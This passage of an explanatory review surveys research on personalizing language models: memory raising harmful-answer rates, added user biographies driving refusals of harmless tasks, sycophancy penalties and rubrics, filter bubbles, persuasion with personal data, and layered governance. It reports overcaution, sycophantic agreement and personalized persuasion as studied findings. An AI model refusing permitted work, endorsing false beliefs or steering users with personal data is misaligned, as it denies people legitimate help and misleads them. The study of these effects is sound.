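Personalization can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave assistants harmless memories of users' hobbies, work and routines, then sent them requests from standard safety tests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers 14.5% of the time without memory and 24.5% to 29.3% with it, depending on which of five memory systems it used. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%.

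The researchers think this happens because a related memory can make a harmful request look innocent. When they added conversations about one theme, such as money trouble, harmful answers increased mainly for requests on related subjects. The system that stored the most abstract memories usually caused the smallest increase.

Other information about a user can make a model more cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found that adding a short biography generally made AI agents refuse more tasks, including harmless ones, and that disclosing a mental health condition often raised refusals further. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks when it had no user information, 38.1% when it had a biography, and 46.0% when the biography mentioned the condition. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of user information, so they don't show which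 effect would be stronger in a current assistant.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that changing reward models' parameters for each user lowered their performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. Performance changed little when the models were personalized with data on Reddit summaries, where annotators mostly agreed. The losses may occur because a user's comparisons about style contain no information about dangerous requests, so fitting a model to them can disturb what it had learned about safety. These tests measure how reward models rank responses, not how often a chatbot refuses requests.

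Ignoring a user's circumstances can also be dangerous. A fasting plan may be reasonable for most adults but could seriously harm someone who takes insulin. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) calls a response user-specifically unsafe if it is safe for the general population but puts a particular group at risk. Its benchmark tests whether a model recognizes that risk and refuses. A pooled reward could easily fail to account for this risk, much as it discounts the Pell Grant information that helps only a minority.

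*PSG-Agent* (2025) adds a safeguard that builds a profile from the chat history and rates each request's risk for that user from 0 to 100. It then allows the request, allows it with precautions, suggests an alternative or refuses. This protects a user who takes insulin only if the profile includes that fact, so the service must handle sensitive health information.

A service could reduce both dangers by letting a profile add restrictions but never remove them. A user's diabetes would then rule out the fasting plan, while an interest in camping wouldn't excuse a request for help with arson. This rule would disadvantage people with good reasons for unusual requests, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses, and users whose profiles trigger needless refusals.

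### Remedies and their costs

The most direct safeguard for a personal reward is a term that user weights can't change:

$$r_u(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_u^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}(x,y) - c\,h(x,y)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the same for everyone. The user's part of the reward must also be limited for the penalty to always outweigh it. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, as in LoRe, that part can differ by at most 1 between two responses. With any $c$ above 1, every harmful response then scores below every harmless one. If the weights are unrestricted, a strong enough preference can outweigh any fixed $c$.

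Including shared data in training gives a weaker guarantee. Dong and colleagues describe a version of Personalized RLHF whose loss has a user-specific part and a user-independent part. The user-independent part trains the model on what a generic user prefers, but it does not limit the reward for a particular user.

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty for sycophancy. They subtract $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

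$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid A=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid A=0\big]}\right\}$$

with both averages taken over the reference model's answers. In the two-answer example, this is simply $b-a$. A penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage of an agreement bonus of 2.5 over an accuracy value of 2, returning agreement to the reference model's 20%.

They also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, but it controls agreement only on average. With personal rewards, a user whose bonus is 4 would still get the false answer after a 0.5-point deduction. A larger penalty would cover that user too, but mistakes by the agreement detector would then do more harm. The system must recognize both that a belief is false and that an answer endorses it, which is difficult when a claim is contested or the endorsement is only implied. Like risk-averse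 scoring, an unreliable penalty can block good answers. The researchers didn't train a model with their correction, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

Another remedy is to decide what an answer says before adapting its style. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that first answers without the persona and then rewrites the answer for the user. With a stated style preference, its accuracy on AIME25 was 48.2%, compared with 32.8% for the ordinary model and 46.7% for TriAlign. But its match to the preferred style was only 18.0%, compared with about 70% for the other two, and it generates every answer twice.

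Style and substance can also be hard to separate in a reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for various values, and the rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". They trained Llama 3.2 3B on rubrics for 20 values selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. The resulting models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics for the opposite values. For randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. A developer who wants a warm tone should therefore check that the rubric doesn't reward endorsing whatever the user believes.

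The same researchers suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction. This takes little computation, but the service has to recognize such questions, and leaving out the profile might also leave out a medical condition that makes an answer dangerous.

A model can instead reason about the risks behind a stated preference. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who doesn't want to share their live location but wants to keep their family updated. A service that sends a location pin on each arrival follows the literal request but creates a log of the person's movements. The paper's method trains a reward model to critique each step of a response's reasoning, including the risks it overlooks, and then uses the reward model's scores to train the policy.

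On their test, a language model judged 76.0% of the original model's responses potentially misleading, compared with 32.3% after this training. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the critiques did slightly better, at 30.7%. On PrefEval, the new method scored 21.0%, while prompting the original model to reason step by step scored 20.3%. The critiques helped the model identify users' unstated wishes, but these results give no reason to add them as a safety measure.

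## Filter bubbles, persuasion and the limits set on personalization

A model can give a user a narrow picture of the world without flattering them or telling them anything false. If it has learned that the user loves driving, it may answer a question about car-free streets accurately but mention only the drawbacks for drivers. Eli Pariser named this kind of narrowing the filter bubble in 2011, when he was writing about web search and news feeds.

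A conversational model creates a filter bubble when information about a user leads it to omit relevant facts or views that it would give other people who asked the same question. Readers of a news feed can scroll past the top-ranked articles, but a chatbot merges its sources into one account, as *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* points out, which makes its omissions harder to inspect than the order of a results page.

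Ben can also narrow the information he gets by asking one-sided questions. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses "echo chamber" for narrowing that comes from the user's own interests and "filter bubble" for narrowing by the system. A chatbot that knows nothing about its users can still produce an echo chamber.

### Whether chatbots narrow what people see

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people in the US to research a disputed policy, such as student loan forgiveness, and write a short essay. Some used web search and the rest a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both systems searched the same balanced set of 47 documents on each topic. In a second experiment, another 148 people used a chatbot that the researchers had slanted toward or against each person's existing view by changing both its documents and its instructions.

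The table gives the share of queries and essay sentences that supported the person's existing view, minus the share that opposed it.

| | Web search | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot on the user's side | Chatbot on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Essay sentences | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |

People using the neutral chatbot asked more one-sided questions than people using the search engine, but their essays were no more one-sided and their opinions didn't change. Each person made only three or four queries, so the gap was about half a query per person. Wording may explain some of it, because a full sentence often reveals an opinion that keywords would hide. Web searchers could also be selective about which links they opened, and on average they opened 4.5 that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Still, when everyone later read two new articles,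 chatbot users favored the one on their own side more strongly than web searchers did.

The slanted chatbots are closer to a personalized model. People whose chatbot took their side asked far more one-sided questions, but didn't rate it as significantly more biased than other people rated the neutral chatbot. A chatbot that took the opposite side made essays somewhat more balanced but hardly changed what people asked. Because the researchers built in the slant by hand, the results show what a filter bubble could do to people, but not whether personalization creates one.

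An empty text box can narrow a search even when the topic isn't controversial. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had people in New York and New Jersey choose among several thousand real events, with a chance to win tickets to the one they picked. People with only a chatbot took 26% longer than people who had filters for date and type of event. Those with both a chatbot and filters valued their chosen event about 22% more than those with the chatbot alone. Without a menu, people asked for the kinds of event they assumed were available, which often weren't in the catalog. Newer models made no difference. People looking for a particular artist or team did equally well with any of the interfaces.

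A much larger field experiment suggests the opposite. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 readers who searched the *Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024. Some of them saw an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual results. With AI answers, the effective number of topics per reader, which is higher when reading is spread more evenly, rose from 4.6 to 5.6. Readers also had more in common, since 55% of those with AI answers encountered at least one of the most widely read topics, compared with 37% of those without.

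These figures count an AI answer as read whenever it appeared on the page. When the researchers counted only the articles that people opened, they found no significant difference in how widely each reader's attention was spread, and slightly fewer readers reached a widely read topic (35% compared with 37%). The AI answers weren't personalized. The researchers also measured topics rather than viewpoints, so a reader could encounter more subjects and still get a one-sided account of each.

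None of these experiments tested a model that learns a user's views over time. Warnings about such models rest mostly on an analogy with recommender systems and social media. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, note that direct evidence on personalized language models is scarce. In their trial, 992 people discussed relationships for five days with a chatbot that had a memory of earlier sessions, a profile from a survey, or neither. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it, but the trial didn't measure the range of views they encountered. *MemBubble* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a related effect, the loss of variety in a model's responses when it uses memory.

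The analogy with recommender systems gives mixed support to the concern about filter bubbles. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* summarizes one study in which traditional recommender algorithms made users more alike without significantly narrowing what each of them consumed. This is nearly the opposite of separating users into individual bubbles.

### What personal data adds to persuasion

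A model with personal information about a user might use it to change the user's mind. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 600 short debates with 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

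When GPT-4 had the personal data, its odds of producing greater agreement were 81% higher than those of a human opponent without the data. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents who received the data did no better than those who didn't.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates the data's effect. The 2025 paper reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, fixed a calculation error and found that the difference was not significant. The data raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 128%. The experiment therefore shows that personalized GPT-4 out-argued ordinary people, but it remains uncertain whether the personalization was responsible.

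Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of personal data much more precisely. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their opinion on a political issue. The researchers personalized the models in three ways:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person gave for it, in the prompt.
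- They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details.
- They trained a reward model on the same details to pick the most persuasive of several replies.

Across all three methods, personal data moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Other changes had much larger effects. A basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o with different later training, but otherwise the same, differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinions. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

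The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 81% figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with AI. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each GPT-4 condition, too few to distinguish a small benefit from a large one. They also assigned people a side, and in every condition except personalized GPT-4, arguing for that side tended to strengthen their support for it. The British participants, by contrast, discussed their own opinions. Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for the facts and evidence that worked well in the larger study.

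Evidence from other work is also mixed, as the review *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) concludes. An earlier test, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive but that tailoring them to people's demographics made them no more so. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stress that better models or methods might still benefit from tailoring. Models' general skill has certainly grown, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tests them against elite competitive debaters. However, the Salvi and Hackenburg experiments used only a short list of facts and opinions about each person. An assistant with months of someone's private conversations would have far more to work with, and neither experiment tested one.

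### What people gain from personalization

A model isn't neutral just because it isn't personalized. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary RLHF already tailors a model to the few workers who supply the comparisons, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one dataset they cite, about 20 workers had provided 80% of the data. A model trained this way may describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like, and a user from elsewhere has to correct it every time.

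Minorities have the most to gain from personalization. In the Pell Grant example, a system using a pooled reward leaves out the grant, although telling everyone about it would produce an average gain of 1.2 units. If the system could identify the users who benefit and tell only them, the average gain would rise to 2, because nobody else would have to read the information.

Kirk and colleagues expect personalization to help people who write in a dialect or a second language, people with disabilities, and students who can't afford a tutor. It could also give users more control, since they would no longer depend on a developer's idea of a good answer. The argument about control is stronger when users choose their own settings than when the system guesses them from behavior, because users may never notice the guessing.

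These are reasons to expect benefits, which the researchers don't claim to have measured. They also point out that the people the defaults serve worst would have to do the most work to correct them. If the best personalized models cost money, people who can't pay may get the least help.

### Law, provider, user

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose dividing the decision among three parties. Law sets the outer limit, ruling out material such as incitement to genocide or child abuse. Within the law, each provider sets its own limits. One company might allow a model with far-left or far-right views, for example, while another permits only centrist ones. The user decides everything else, including matters such as tone and reading level. If $C$ is what the model is able to do, $L$ is what the law allows and $P$ is what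 the provider allows, the user can choose anything in

$$C \cap L \cap P$$

No one can override a limit set at a higher level. If the law forbids something, a provider can't permit it, and Ben can't restore what the provider has ruled out.

The 2023 version of the proposal also lets providers add requirements. A company could require its model to present several viewpoints on contentious subjects, regardless of the information it has about the user. Ben could still get a short, sarcastic answer about car-free streets, but it would have to mention the benefits to pedestrians. This would directly limit filter bubbles, but it would also somewhat restrict his freedom to choose a partisan assistant.

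The proposal is weakest at the provider level. Many companies build their products on a few large models, so a restriction set by one developer applies to every product built on its model. Kirk and colleagues began by objecting that a few developers decide whose values count. Their framework makes this power explicit and subject to law, but the same developers would still decide most contested questions.

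### A jury of reward models

A provider could instead let a cross-section of people decide. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a way to do this with personalized reward models, meant for decisions that affect a whole community, such as how to moderate an online forum. It has three stages:

1. The developer learns shared reward features and user weights from many people's comparisons, using a method such as LoRe. Each person's reward model can then serve as a juror.
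2. When a decision comes up, a language model proposes a varied set of responses. Each juror's reward model ranks them all, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. As values change, the developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions. It keeps the features fixed, fits only the newcomers' weights, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

The last stage is meant to prevent value lock-in, where a widely used AI system keeps applying the values that prevailed when it was trained. Fitting a few weights takes much less computation than retraining the system.

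Freedman's main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes and passes those votes to each juror's next choice. Unlike the Borda count, it gives the same result if the language model proposes two nearly identical responses. But it does not account for how strongly each juror feels, and neither does a simple majority vote.

The proof of concept used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set by hand how much each group valued six moral qualities, including equality, loyalty and respect for authority. Reward models fitted to these people's comparisons matched their true preferences on 86% to 91% of response pairs. Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

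When all the jurors came from one century, four different voting rules picked the same response in seven of nine cases. The choice of rule mattered more for juries drawn equally from all three centuries. On gender equality and marriage, the two rules that rely on first-place votes usually chose the 16th-century jury's favorite, while Borda and a rule based on head-to-head contests usually chose the 20th century's. The 16th-century jurors probably had this advantage because they agreed with one another the most and so concentrated their first-place votes on one response. Whoever picks the voting rule can therefore decide the outcome, even with a balanced jury.

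The simulation shows how the procedure works but provides little evidence about real people. Freedman wrote the differences between the centuries into the data and supplied the six features instead of learning them. With real users, LoRe has had difficulty outperforming a pooled reward, so its jurors might not vote as the people they represent would.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury can drift from the population. Suppose the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last $\omega$ periods, and the population's tastes move by at most $\delta$ in each period. Then

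$$W(\text{jury}, \text{population}) \le \text{fitting error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the jurors' tastes and the population's. If tastes move by at most 0.1 a year, a jury recruited over five years adds at most 0.2 from being out of date. Recruiting over fewer years reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors, which raises the sampling error.

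The bound covers only tastes that the original features can express. If people start to care about something else, the developer would have to learn new features from fresh comparisons.
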